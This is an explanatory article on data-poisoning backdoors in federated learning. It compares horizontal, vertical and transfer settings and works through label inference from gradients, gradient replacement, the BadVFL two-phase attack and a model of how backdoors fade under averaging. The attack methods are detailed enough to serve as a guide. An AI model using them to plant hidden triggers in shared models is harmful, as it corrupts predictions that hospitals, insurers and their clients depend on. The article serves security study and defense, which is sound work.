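# Data-poisoning backdoors in horizontal, vertical and federated transfer learning

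## The three federated settings and what a backdoor is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not share. Each party computes on its own records and passes on only the results, which are changed model weights in some versions and intermediate vectors in others. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), for models that learn from what people type and photograph on their phones. Banks, hospitals and other organisations that cannot pool their records for legal or commercial reasons later adopted the idea.

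A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learns during training. The model assigns any input containing a certain pattern, the trigger, to a class chosen by the attacker, the target class, and classifies other inputs normally. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means altering part of the training data. Someone who trains a model on their own dataset can search it for altered examples, but in federated learning no party can inspect the others' data, because the method is designed to keep that data private. How much a malicious party can do depends on how the parties' datasets overlap.

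Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, set out the division into three settings that most later work follows. They picture each party's data as a table with a row for every sample and a column for every feature, plus labels if the party has any. Write $I$ for the set of sample identities, $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the labels. For any two parties $i$ and $j$:

- Horizontal federated learning: $X_i = X_j$, $Y_i = Y_j$, $I_i \neq I_j$. Two regional banks record the same things about different customers.
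- Vertical federated learning: $X_i \neq X_j$, $Y_i \neq Y_j$, $I_i = I_j$. A bank and an online shop in one city know different things about the same residents. Usually only one party has the labels.
- Federated transfer learning: $X_i \neq X_j$, $Y_i \neq Y_j$, $I_i \neq I_j$. A bank in China and an online shop in the United States have few customers and few features in common.

In a hypothetical example of the horizontal setting, ten hospitals each have scans of their own patients and want a model that tells diseased from healthy tissue. In the vertical setting, an insurer might want to predict each applicant's risk, while a hospital and a wearables firm hold health and activity records on the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with nearly the same three parties. In the transfer setting, the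 ten hospitals might have too few scans to train a whole network, so they start from one that somebody else trained on public images.

### Horizontal learning: averaging the weights

The parties in horizontal learning are called clients, and a server coordinates them. Health care is the usual example. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, describe hospitals that record the same clinical features for different patients, and *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives a similar example.

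Let $K$ clients hold $n$ samples between them, with $n_k$ at client $k$, and let $P_k$ index that client's samples. McMahan and colleagues write the goal of training as a weighted average of the clients' losses:

$$\min_w f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in P_k} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

Here $w$ is the model's weights and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The formula is the average loss over the pooled data, rearranged so that each client can compute its own term locally. A hospital with 2,000 of the federation's 20,000 scans has its loss weighted by one tenth.

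Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds. Round $t$ goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients, the set $S_t$, and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each selected client cuts its data into small batches and makes $E$ passes over them. For each batch $b$ it takes a step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
3. Each selected client sends its new weights $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server. The data stay where they are.
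4. The server averages what it receives, with weights that add up to one:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j} \, w^k_{t+1}$$

Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't generally produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random weights, and got a bad model. When both started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model. Federated averaging depends on this, so the server begins every round by sending all participants the same $w_t$.

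An attacker who controls a selected client can influence every weight in the network, but the server dilutes that client's update by combining it with the others. The dilution depends on the client's dataset size, $n_k$, which the client itself may report. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, note that a dishonest client could lie about this number to gain influence. They also note that a server has trouble telling a malicious update from an unusual one because clients' data differ, or are non-IID. For example, one hospital may treat mostly children and another may have an older scanner, so their honest updates point in different directions.

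Privacy techniques can further limit what the server sees. In the architecture that Yang and colleagues describe, clients mask their updates, and the server aggregates them without learning anything about any one participant. Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the participants are honest and that the threat is a server that follows the protocol but is curious. This assumption excludes clients that poison their data.

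After training, each client has the full model and uses it alone.

### Vertical learning: embeddings up, gradients back

In vertical learning, no party has a full copy of the model. The active party has the labels and runs the task, while the passive parties contribute features. Each party has its own network, called the bottom model, which turns that party's features into a vector called an embedding. The active party also has the top model, a classifier that takes all the parties' embeddings together as input. The active party may have no features of its own. *Vertical Federated Learning*, a survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), mentions a working case in which the Chinese bank WeBank and an invoice agency build risk models for business customers.

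Before training, the parties have to find out which people they have in common. They do this by entity alignment, typically with private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that gives both sides the shared identities without exposing the rest of either list. Then the training loop starts:

1. The active party draws a batch of sample identities and sends it to the passive parties.
2. Each party $k$ looks up its features $x_k$ for those people, computes the embeddings $H_k = G_k(x_k; \theta_k)$ with its bottom model $G_k$, and sends $H_k$ to the active party.
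3. The active party joins the embeddings end to end, runs the top model on them, compares the predictions with the labels to get the loss $\ell$, and updates the top model.
4. The active party sends each party the gradient $\partial \ell / \partial H_k$, which tells that party how the loss would change if its embeddings changed.
5. Each party carries the gradient back through its own network and updates its weights $\theta_k$. Write $g_i$ for the gradient it received for person $i$, and $J_i$ for the matrix that tells how that person's embedding shifts when the weights shift. With learning rate $\eta$, the step is:

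$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta \sum_i J_i^{\top} g_i$$

The insurer knows who turned out to be a bad risk but never sees a heart-rate trace, while the wearables firm has the traces but no labels. Zhao and colleagues add that a passive party need not even know what the task is. This lack of knowledge hampers an attacker, who must infer the labels indirectly (label inference) before tying a trigger to a target class.

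Nothing in the training loop forces the wearables firm to compute its embeddings honestly, so it can send any vector it likes, both during training and when the model makes predictions. Each firm holds part of the model, so all of them have to take part in every prediction. For each applicant, the insurer asks the passive parties for embeddings, and the top model uses them to make the prediction. Zhao and colleagues add that splitting the model this way also makes it impractical to remove a suspected party, since the insurer would typically have to rebuild the whole system without it.

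In the unencrypted protocol, the active party sees every party's embeddings side by side. Liu and colleagues' survey also describes versions that encrypt the embeddings and gradients, where the active party can't see the other parties' embeddings.

### Two things called federated transfer learning

The third name covers two rather different arrangements, and it matters which one an experiment used.

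The older one comes from Liu, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *A Secure Federated Transfer Learning Framework*. Party A has labelled samples. Party B has samples with other features and no labels. A few people appear in both datasets, and A knows the labels of some of B's samples. (Think of the insurer in one country and a wearables firm that sells mostly in another.) Each party trains a network that maps its own features to a vector of length $d$, and the aim is for the two networks to land in a common space, where a vector from B can stand next to a vector from A and mean the same sort of thing. The training objective has three parts:

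$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \gamma \mathcal{L}_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_3^A + \mathcal{L}_3^B\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the prediction loss on the B samples whose labels A knows. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is an alignment loss over the shared people, for instance the squared distance between A's vector and B's vector for the same person. The $\mathcal{L}_3$ terms keep the network weights small, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance. To label a new sample from B with vector $u^B_j$, the parties compute

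$$\varphi(u^B_j) = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{i=1}^{N_A} y^A_i \, u^A_i \cdot u^B_j$$

where A's $N_A$ labels $y^A_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$. It works like a vote among A's customers in which those who most resemble the newcomer count most.

Sources disagree about whether both parties must take part in that vote. Yang and colleagues say that both are needed at inference, as they are in the 2018 framework, where B sends an encrypted vector and A returns the label. In *Secure and Efficient Federated Transfer Learning* (2019), the parties also compute the prediction together. But the 2022 survey lists transfer learning as needing no joint inference, and Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi (2024), in *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning*, have the party without labels predict alone. For the original protocol, the papers that define it should take precedence. A variant might still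 let B predict alone, because A contributes only a single vector to the formula, the label-weighted sum, and could give that vector to B. The 2018 protocol never gives it to B unencrypted.

The newer arrangement goes back to *FedHealth* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a system for recognising activities from wearable sensors. A server first trains a network on public data and sends it to users. They train it on their own data and upload the results, which the server combines into a new shared model. Each user then adapts that model privately, with the convolutional layers (the feature extractor) frozen, meaning that their weights don't change, and only the fully connected layers after them (the head) trained. Chen and colleagues reason that early layers pick up general patterns that carry over from person to person, while later ones are specific to the task and the user. They tested this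 on motion data from 30 people carrying a smartphone at the waist, of whom 25 supplied the server's data and five served as the isolated users. Average accuracy on the five was 99.4%, against 94.1% without federation.

Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2026) describe their attack in *Let's focus* as the first backdoor attack on federated transfer learning. They take FedHealth as their baseline but freeze the extractor before the clients train together, so the clients train only the head and the server averages only the heads. The attack experiments on federated transfer learning use this second meaning, in which the server pretrains the extractor and the clients train what comes after it.

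This setup fits the definition by Yang and colleagues poorly. A server can only average heads of the same shape, so the clients have to share the extractor's output format and the list of classes. Arazzi and colleagues run their main image tests on ordinary benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where every input already has the same format. The training procedure is horizontal learning with most of the network frozen. An attack's success in these tests is therefore no evidence about the two-party protocol of 2018, in which a malicious party would control its own network and take part in every prediction.

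### Backdoors, and how to measure them

The simplest trigger is a patch. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a small "x" in the corner of images of handwritten digits and, in a second experiment, stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. Their sign detector reliably recognised the sticker and lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images.

For the hospitals, let the patch be a small white square in the corner of a scan and let the target class be "healthy". Stamping the square on a scan $x$ gives

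$$T(x) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $p$ is the patch, $m$ is a mask that equals one inside the square and zero elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Suppose a malicious hospital stamps 100 of its 2,000 scans, all of diseased patients, and relabels them "healthy". That is dirty-label poisoning, at a poisoning rate of 5% of the hospital's own data and 0.5% of the federation's 20,000 scans. (Papers quote both kinds of rate, and the two are easy to mix up.) In clean-label poisoning the hospital would leave all labels as they are, for instance by stamping only scans that already carry the label "healthy".

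What the attacker wants from training is a model that does two jobs at once. Adapting the formula that Nguyen and colleagues give, with $D$ for clean samples, $D_p$ for the samples to poison and $t$ for the target class:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{x_i \in D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)), t\big)$$

The training algorithm treats the second sum just like the first. A hospital that has stamped and relabelled its scans can follow the prescribed local training exactly and still teach the model the rule, though the rule may not survive the averaging. This problem does not arise in the setting Gu and colleagues studied, where a malicious contractor controls the entire training run.

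Each of the two sums has a measure to go with it. Main-task accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of triggered test inputs assigned to } t}{\text{number of triggered test inputs}}$$

If the model classifies 930 of 1,000 stamped scans as "healthy", the attack success rate (ASR) is 93%. This figure is meaningful only if the stamped scans came from diseased patients, because a healthy patient's scan would be classified as "healthy" without any backdoor. The ASR also needs a baseline, since a model that misses 4% of diseased scans without an attack will still show an ASR of about 4%.

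An attack that lowers main-task accuracy tends to be noticed. Gu and colleagues point out that in earlier work on collaborative training, poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, which anyone who tested it on held-out data would probably notice. A backdoor passes that test because the held-out data contain no white squares to trigger it.

In data poisoning the attacker changes only the training data, while in model poisoning the attacker tampers with the update itself by changing the gradients or the training objective. Hallaji and colleagues make this distinction but warn that some authors count data poisoning as a kind of model poisoning. The best-known example of model poisoning is model replacement, from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). That paper found that a naive backdoored update mostly cancels out in the average and that the shared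 model soon forgets it. The attacker therefore multiplies the update by roughly the factor by which averaging will shrink it, so that the attacker's model replaces the shared one in a single round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement effective but less realistic than having several malicious clients send backdoored updates over many rounds, because model replacement assumes a stronger attacker.

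A data-poisoning attacker has access to quite different things in each of the three settings. In the table, "transfer" means the newer arrangement with the frozen extractor.

| Setting | Samples and features | Labels | Weights an attacker can influence | What the defender sees | Who acts at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Each client has its own samples, with all the features | Each client has its own | All of them, diluted by averaging | The server sees each client's update but no data; with secure aggregation, only the combined update | Each client alone, with a full copy of the model |
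| Vertical | All parties share the samples; each has its own features | Active party only | The attacker's own bottom model directly; the top model, and through it the other bottom models, by way of the embeddings | The active party sees all embeddings and labels but no passive party's raw features | All parties together, the attacker included |
| Transfer | Each client has its own samples; the public data and the pretrained extractor are open to all | Each client has its own | The head only, diluted by averaging | The server sees updates to the head but no private data | Each client alone, with the extractor and a head |

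The last column also affects how easily an attacker can use the backdoor, which ASR figures don't measure. In horizontal and transfer learning, the backdoored model runs at another hospital, and the attacker still has to get a scan with a white square into it. In vertical learning, the insurer requests an embedding from the wearables firm for every policy application, so the firm can put the trigger directly in the embedding it returns.

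## Control over labels, and what an attacker without labels can do

A model acquires a backdoor only if training connects the trigger with the target class. The simplest way to make that connection is to put the target label on samples that carry the trigger. The 100 scans that the malicious hospital stamped and relabelled "healthy" show diseased-looking tissue, which is labelled "diseased" in the hospital's other scans. Only the square sets the 100 scans apart, so the model can reduce its loss on them most easily by learning that the square means "healthy".

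A model is much less likely to learn the trigger from clean-label poisoning. If the stamped scans already carry the correct label "healthy", the model can classify them from the tissue. The loss on them soon becomes small, leaving little gradient for learning the square. A clean-label attacker therefore usually has to do more, such as altering the samples until the model can no longer distinguish them from another class. In ordinary machine learning, the extra work makes the attack harder to detect, because anyone who inspects the data finds labels that match the images, but this advantage matters less when the data stay private.

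Clients in horizontal learning own their labels and can change them. Clients in transfer learning that train a head on a frozen extractor can do the same, although the head may be unable to learn the trigger they choose. The active party in vertical learning can also change its labels. Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, point out that a malicious active party would only have to compute its gradients from changed labels and otherwise follow the protocol. They consider an attack by a passive party more likely in practice, though such an attack is much harder.

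A passive party, such as the wearables firm, can't change or see the labels. Because it doesn't know which of its records belong to the target class, it can't carry out even simple clean-label poisoning. Party B in the 2018 two-party transfer protocol is in much the same position.

### Reading a label from its gradient

The passive party does receive one thing that depends on the labels, namely the gradient on its embeddings. How much it can learn from that gradient depends on the top model. In the simplest design, which Liu, Yi and Chen examine first, each bottom model puts out one number per class. The active party adds up the parties' numbers to get the logits $h$ and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. It has no trainable weights of its own. For a person whose true class is $c$, the cross-entropy loss is

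$$\ell = -\log p_c = -h_c + \log \sum_{v} e^{h_v}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{h_j}}{\sum_v e^{h_v}}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit for class $j$ gives $p_j$ from the second term, and an extra $-1$ from the first term if $j = c$. With $y$ for the vector that has a one at the true class and zeros elsewhere,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = p - y$$

Every softmax probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so only the entry for the true class is negative. Because $h$ is a plain sum of the parties' outputs, each party receives this same vector as its gradient.

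Suppose the insurer sorts applicants into three risk classes. For one applicant the model currently gives $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, and the true class is 2. The wearables firm receives

$$(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) - (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$$

and the minus sign gives the label away. The firm needs no labelled examples for this, and it works from the first batch, when the model's predictions are still worthless. It yields only the number of the class, though. The firm knows that the applicant belongs to class 2, which is not the same as knowing that class 2 means "high risk".

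The firm can also use the vector to relabel the applicant. It adds 1 to the negative entry to recover $p$, then subtracts 1 from the entry for the target class, say class 1, to get $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. This is the gradient the insurer would have sent if its records had put the applicant in class 1. The firm trains its own bottom model on this forged gradient, and the change reaches the other parties only through the altered embeddings.

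### Labels from batch averages

Labels can still leak when the individual gradients are encrypted. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that use homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In these systems, a trusted third party decrypts only the gradient of each party's weights, averaged over a batch.

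Look at the last layer of the attacker's bottom model, which turns $M$ features into scores for $C$ classes. For a batch of $B$ people, the averaged gradient of that layer's weights is, up to a constant factor,

$$Q = U A$$

The attacker receives $Q$, a $C \times M$ matrix, and knows $A$, the $B \times M$ matrix of features, because its own network computed them. It does not know $U$, a $C \times B$ matrix with one column $p - y$ for each person. Each class gives $M$ equations in $B$ unknowns. If the $B$ feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires $B \leq M$, the equations have a single solution, and the attacker reads every label in the batch from the signs in $U$. A last layer with 32 input features could therefore expose every label in a batch of 32 people.

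Larger batches leave many solutions, so the same paper uses gradient inversion for them. For each example in the batch, the attacker guesses the label and the other party's scores, computes the averaged gradient that these guesses would produce, and adjusts the guesses until that gradient matches the real one. On CIFAR-10, with each image split between two parties, this recovered 97.7% of the labels at a batch size of 128 and 89.3% at 2,048. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it recovered 99.9% and 92.2%. More classes can make the task easier because a batch with more varied labels leaves fewer combinations that fit the same average.

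The attacker can also relabel under encryption. It can turn the encrypted $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$ into the encrypted $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ by adding an encrypted 1 at the true class and subtracting an encrypted 1 at the target class, without seeing the probabilities. It must know the true class, so it first has to watch a separate training run and infer the labels from that.

These methods need no labelled samples, but they work only if the active party merely sums the scores. The theorem and the gradient inversion both require the columns of $U$ to be $p - y$.

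### What a trainable top model hides

Most vertical systems in current research have a top model with weights of its own, as in the insurer's case. The embedding then no longer has one entry per class. If $J$ is the matrix that describes how the logits respond to a party's embedding, the gradient sent to that party is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H} = J^{\top}(p - y)$$

and only the active party knows $J$. Let the top model be a single linear layer with three classes and a two-number embedding, and let its weights (invented here) be

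$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The earlier applicant, with $p - y = (0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$, now produces the gradient $(0.2, -0.95)$. The firm can't infer the class from its signs. But a second applicant of class 2, for whom the model gives $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, produces $(0.15, -0.8)$, which points in nearly the same direction. An applicant of class 1 with the first applicant's probabilities produces $(-0.3, 0.55)$. The firm can still group the first two applicants together and separate the third, but it can't tell which class either group is.

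Embeddings can also form clusters if the bottom model has learned to separate the classes. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients cluster by class only early in training, while embeddings do so only once the bottom model has begun to extract useful information.

Clustering embeddings may still recover few of the labels. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested two standard attacks on embeddings. One sorts the embeddings into clusters, and the other, model completion, attaches a classifier to the attacker's bottom model and fine-tunes it on a few labelled samples. With a single passive party, clustering recovered 85.5% of the labels of handwritten digits but only 18.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%. Model completion reached 93.9% and 29.6%, respectively. An attack that sorts gradients did very badly even on the digits,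 sometimes worse than guessing.

They argue that the bottom model mostly learns the structure of its own features, and the top model connects that structure with labels. If so, embedding attacks succeed where the classes happen to match visible groups in the data. To test this, they kept the images and changed the task, for instance from naming a digit to telling odd from even. The clustering score on the digits dropped from 85.5% to 17.0%.

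Most of that drop comes from rescaling the scores for chance. Accuracy on a two-class task is divided by 50% and multiplied by 10%, so a perfect attack scores 20%. A score of 17.0% means the attacker got about 85% of the odd-or-even labels right, practically the same as on the original task. Model completion went from 93.9% to 18.7%, which is about 93% before rescaling. The results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are better evidence of a drop, because the clustering score fell from 20.5% to 9.6%, just under the 10% expected from guessing on this scale.

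An active party also leaks fewer labels when it keeps more of the layers in the top model. Moving three layers from the top model to the bottom model raised the share of SVHN labels recovered by clustering from 20.5% to 73.0%. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that targeted backdoors in vertical learning may be harder than earlier work suggested, because the attacker has to infer labels first. Some attacks, however, need the label of only one sample.

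### Borrowing the gradient of one known sample

In gradient replacement, which Liu, Yi and Chen proposed in 2020, the attacker starts with one clean sample that it knows is in the target class. Liu and colleagues think such a sample is usually easy to get. For example, an employee of the wearables firm who holds a policy with the insurer knows the insurer's decision in their own case. Zhao and colleagues disagree, because a passive party may not know the classes or the task.

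When the known sample comes up in training, the attacker stores the gradient $g_{\text{rec}}$ that it receives for it. For each sample that carries the trigger, it discards the true gradient and uses the stored one, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$. In the notation of the vertical training loop, the triggered samples contribute

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta \, \gamma \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{triggered}} J_i^{\top} g_{\text{rec}}$$

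where $J_i$ again describes how sample $i$'s embedding shifts with the attacker's weights. The stored gradient pushes the known sample's embedding towards whatever the active party reads as the target class, and the attacker gives the triggered samples the same push. It doesn't have to find out what their real labels are.

The experiments had two passive parties, one of them malicious, and a separate active party. In the first experiment, the attacker held the lower half of each handwritten digit and brightened four pixels in 600 of the 60,000 training images. The second used NUS-WIDE, a collection of tagged photographs. One party held the image features and the attacker held the text features. The attacker used a trigger already in the data, a value of 1 in the last text feature, which occurs in 152 of the 60,000 training samples. Of these, 125 show animals and 3 show buildings, and the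 attacker aimed to have all samples with this trigger classified as buildings. With $\gamma = 10$ and no trainable top model, the backdoor worked on both datasets and main-task accuracy stayed high.

A trainable top model also hinders this attack, but for a different reason. The active party still has the correct labels of the triggered samples, so as the attacker moves their embeddings, the top model learns to map the new embeddings back to those labels. Liu, Yi and Chen try to prevent this by sending random vectors for the triggered samples during training and the poisoned embeddings only at inference. When they gave the active party a layer of 32 units, this version failed on the digits and succeeded on NUS-WIDE. One known sample can therefore be enough against a trainable top model, but opposite results on two datasets aren't enough to tell when.

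The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues extends the method to encrypted training. For each triggered sample, the attacker picks a known sample of the target class at random, sends its embedding in place of the triggered sample's, and applies the known sample's encrypted gradient, again multiplied by $\gamma$. The attacker can also send a random vector instead of the known sample's embedding. The experiments used ten known samples, though one would be enough in principle. In some runs, the model assigned more than 90% of triggered inputs to the target class. The CIFAR tests had only 20 triggered images, so each image accounted for five percentage points of the result. The active party again had no trainable top model.

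### Inferring labels first and poisoning later

In *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023), the attacker spends the first part of training finding labels and the rest carrying out a clean-label attack. *BadVFL* assumes the attacker has some labelled samples from the same distribution as the training data, such as 40 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100. In the first phase, the attacker behaves honestly. It runs the labelled samples through its bottom model, trains a substitute for the top model on the resulting embeddings, and uses the substitute to guess the labels of all its training samples.

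With these guesses it picks a source class and a target class. In the second phase it tries to make triggered samples of the source class and samples of the target class look the same to the top model:

$$\min_{G} \sum_i \left\| G(x_i^{s} + \delta) - G(x_i^{t}) \right\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon$$

Here $G$ is the attacker's bottom model, $x_i^{s}$ and $x_i^{t}$ are its shares of samples from the source and target classes, $\delta$ is the trigger, and $\epsilon$ limits the trigger's size. The attacker replaces some of its target-class samples with poisoned versions, and the active party goes on training with the true labels. The wearables firm can't change the insurer's "refuse" labels to "accept", but it can make the records of some accepted people resemble triggered records of refused people. Training with the insurer's own labels then trains the top model to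 output "accept" for similar embeddings. The firm uses clean labels because it can't change them, whether or not it cares about stealth.

The attacker has to decide when to change phase. In a run of 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target-class samples poisoned, Naseri and colleagues measured the following:

| Last round of label inference | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
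| 30 | 73% | 79% |
| 60 | 85% | 77% |
| 80 | 61% | 80% |
| 90 | 37% | 81% |

Without an attack, the accuracy was 81%. An attacker who switches too early works with bad labels, and one who switches too late leaves too few rounds for the top model to learn the trigger. The best time to switch was also round 60 for CIFAR-100, and round 70 for two other datasets. As a rule of thumb, the attacker should switch when the joint model has reached about 70% of its final accuracy. But a passive party doesn't see that accuracy and would have to estimate the time from experience with similar tasks.

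The first phase takes longer when there are more parties. With ten parties and 200 rounds, the attackers did not leave it until round 140. This agrees with the 2026 finding by Liu and colleagues that each bottom model's output is less closely tied to the labels when more parties share the features.

Naseri and colleagues' attack needs to recognise the source and target classes, but mistakes about the others hardly matter, so overall label accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. They put the accuracy needed at roughly 60%, but the attack also worked below that when they gave the attacker labelled samples for only some of CIFAR-10's ten classes. With seven classes covered, label accuracy was 55% and ASR was 85%. With four covered, label accuracy fell to 34% and ASR was still 84%. If images from the uncovered classes count as errors, an attacker who knows four classes can't label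 more than about 40% of images correctly, so 34% is close to the maximum.

How easily an attacker could reach that level is uncertain. The 2021 study of encrypted training quotes 61.8% to 71.5% for model completion on CIFAR-10, with one to twelve labelled samples per class. The 2026 re-test got 29.6% with the same kind of attack but a different network and a larger top model. Published success rates for two-phase attacks therefore depend partly on how the active party divides the network, which the attacker doesn't control.

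### Label inference in federated transfer learning

Clients in transfer learning already have the labels they would need for a backdoor, but they still face label inference by the server. *Personalized Label Inference Attack in Federated Transfer Learning via Contrastive Meta Learning* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) assumes a server that follows the protocol but tries to infer a client's labels.

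In FedRep, the clients share the feature extractor and keep their heads private. The reverse arrangement freezes the extractor and has the server average the heads. In each round of FedRep, a client first trains its head with the extractor frozen, then trains the extractor with the head frozen, and uploads only the extractor. The server therefore never sees the layer that outputs class scores. But the extractor still carries some trace of the client's labels, because the client trained it against a head fitted to them.

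To find the trace, the server needs its own labelled samples. The experiments used 500, including 150 from the target client. The server runs them through the uploaded extractor, collects every layer's output, and trains a classifier to predict labels from these outputs. A second network compares the extractor the server sent out with the one the client returned, to highlight what is specific to this client.

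The tests had 20 clients with 3,000 samples each, and varied how unevenly the classes were spread among them. On CIFAR-10, in the sixth round, the attack predicted between 67.9% and 79.1% of labels correctly, depending on the client and the spread. Two older attacks predicted between 26.7% and 40.2% correctly. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they measure label accuracy and involve no trigger. With the most even spread, the attack reached about 77%, while the clients' own models were 52.8% accurate. An attacker can hardly extract labels from a model more accurately than the model predicts them, so the two figures probably come from different samples, and the 77% is hard to interpret as a measure of what leaks.

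This is an attack on privacy, not a backdoor. The server does not change the training, so the clients' models behave exactly as they would without the attack.

The attack also does not directly apply to the two-party protocol of 2018, where no server collects extractors. In that protocol, A returns predictions to party B, which gives B a source of labels that a passive party in vertical learning lacks. After training, B could collect predicted labels for its own samples and use them to choose which samples to poison if the parties train again. B still could not change the labels that A trains on.

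## Horizontal learning: how one client's poisoned data reaches the shared model

A malicious hospital can relabel its own scans, but the server then mixes its update with the others. Suppose it now stamps and relabels only 20 of its 2,000 scans, a poisoning rate of 1%. With ten hospitals of equal size, the poisoned share of all samples is

$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{20}{2{,}000} = \frac{20}{20{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

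### Averaging, and the rounds after it

The 0.1% figure is an exact measure of the attacker's influence only if each hospital computes a single gradient over all its data and the server averages the gradients. That average equals the gradient on the pooled data, which contains 20 poisoned scans and 19,980 clean ones. In federated averaging, each hospital takes many training steps before the server averages the models. The malicious hospital trains on its scans several times, and by the end its own copy of the model may classify nearly every stamped scan as "healthy".

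The client with poisoned data changes the weights it receives by $\Delta$ before returning them. The server adds $\Delta/10$ to the shared model, along with a tenth of each honest update. A higher poisoning rate or more passes over the data can strengthen the backdoor in $\Delta$, but the server still scales $\Delta$ by one tenth.

Training at the other nine hospitals erodes the rule about the square, even though they have no stamped scans and so nothing in their data contradicts it. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this using a single weight that the attacker has raised. If honest clients also use that weight for the main task, one of their updates eventually pushes it back down, and the chance that the raised value survives shrinks with every round. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* attributes the fading of a lone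 client's backdoor to the same process, catastrophic forgetting.

A rough model shows how planting and erosion balance out. Let $b_t$, between 0 and 1, stand for the strength of the backdoor in the shared model at round $t$. Assume that a malicious client's training always brings its own copy to 1, and that an honest client's training multiplies the strength by $1-d$. If the malicious clients have a combined weight $q$ in each average, then

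$$b_{t+1} = q + (1-q)(1-d)\,b_t, \qquad b_\infty = \frac{q}{q + d - qd}$$

With $q = 0.1$, the strength settles at 0.69 for an invented erosion rate of $d = 0.05$ and at 0.36 for $d = 0.2$. After the attacker leaves, only erosion remains, so at $d = 0.05$ the strength halves in about 14 rounds. Real networks are less regular, because a scan's predicted class flips only when the strength passes a threshold, but most attack designs can be understood as attempts to raise $q$ or lower $d$.

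### Which clients take part, and how their data differ

A server with many clients selects only a few per round. Suppose there are 100 clients of equal size, one of them malicious, and the server picks ten at random each round. The malicious client joins one round in ten, with a weight of 1/10. If all 100 took part, it would have a weight of 1/100 in every round. Its average influence is the same in both cases, but sampling concentrates it in fewer rounds. With $d = 0.05$, the rough model gives a strength of 0.22 just after each round the malicious client joins, compared with a steady 0.17 when all clients take part.

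Having more malicious clients makes the gaps shorter but doesn't close them. With ten malicious clients among the 100, the server picks one per round on average, and yet the share of rounds with none at all is

$$\binom{90}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.33$$

The server's own learning rate matters too, and it helps to explain why early work thought so little of data poisoning. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, have the server compute

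$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

where $G^t$ is the shared model, $L_i^{t+1}$ is what client $i$ returns, $n$ is the number of all clients, $m$ is the number picked per round, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. Plain averaging corresponds to $\eta = n/m$. For the CIFAR-10 photographs they used $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, so each update counted for 1/100, a tenth of its weight under plain averaging. In the rough model, this leaves the final strength of the backdoor unchanged but makes it build up ten times more slowly, and their runs lasted 100 rounds. When they put a pixel pattern into 5 of every 64 training images, the ASR stayed at 10%, which is chance.

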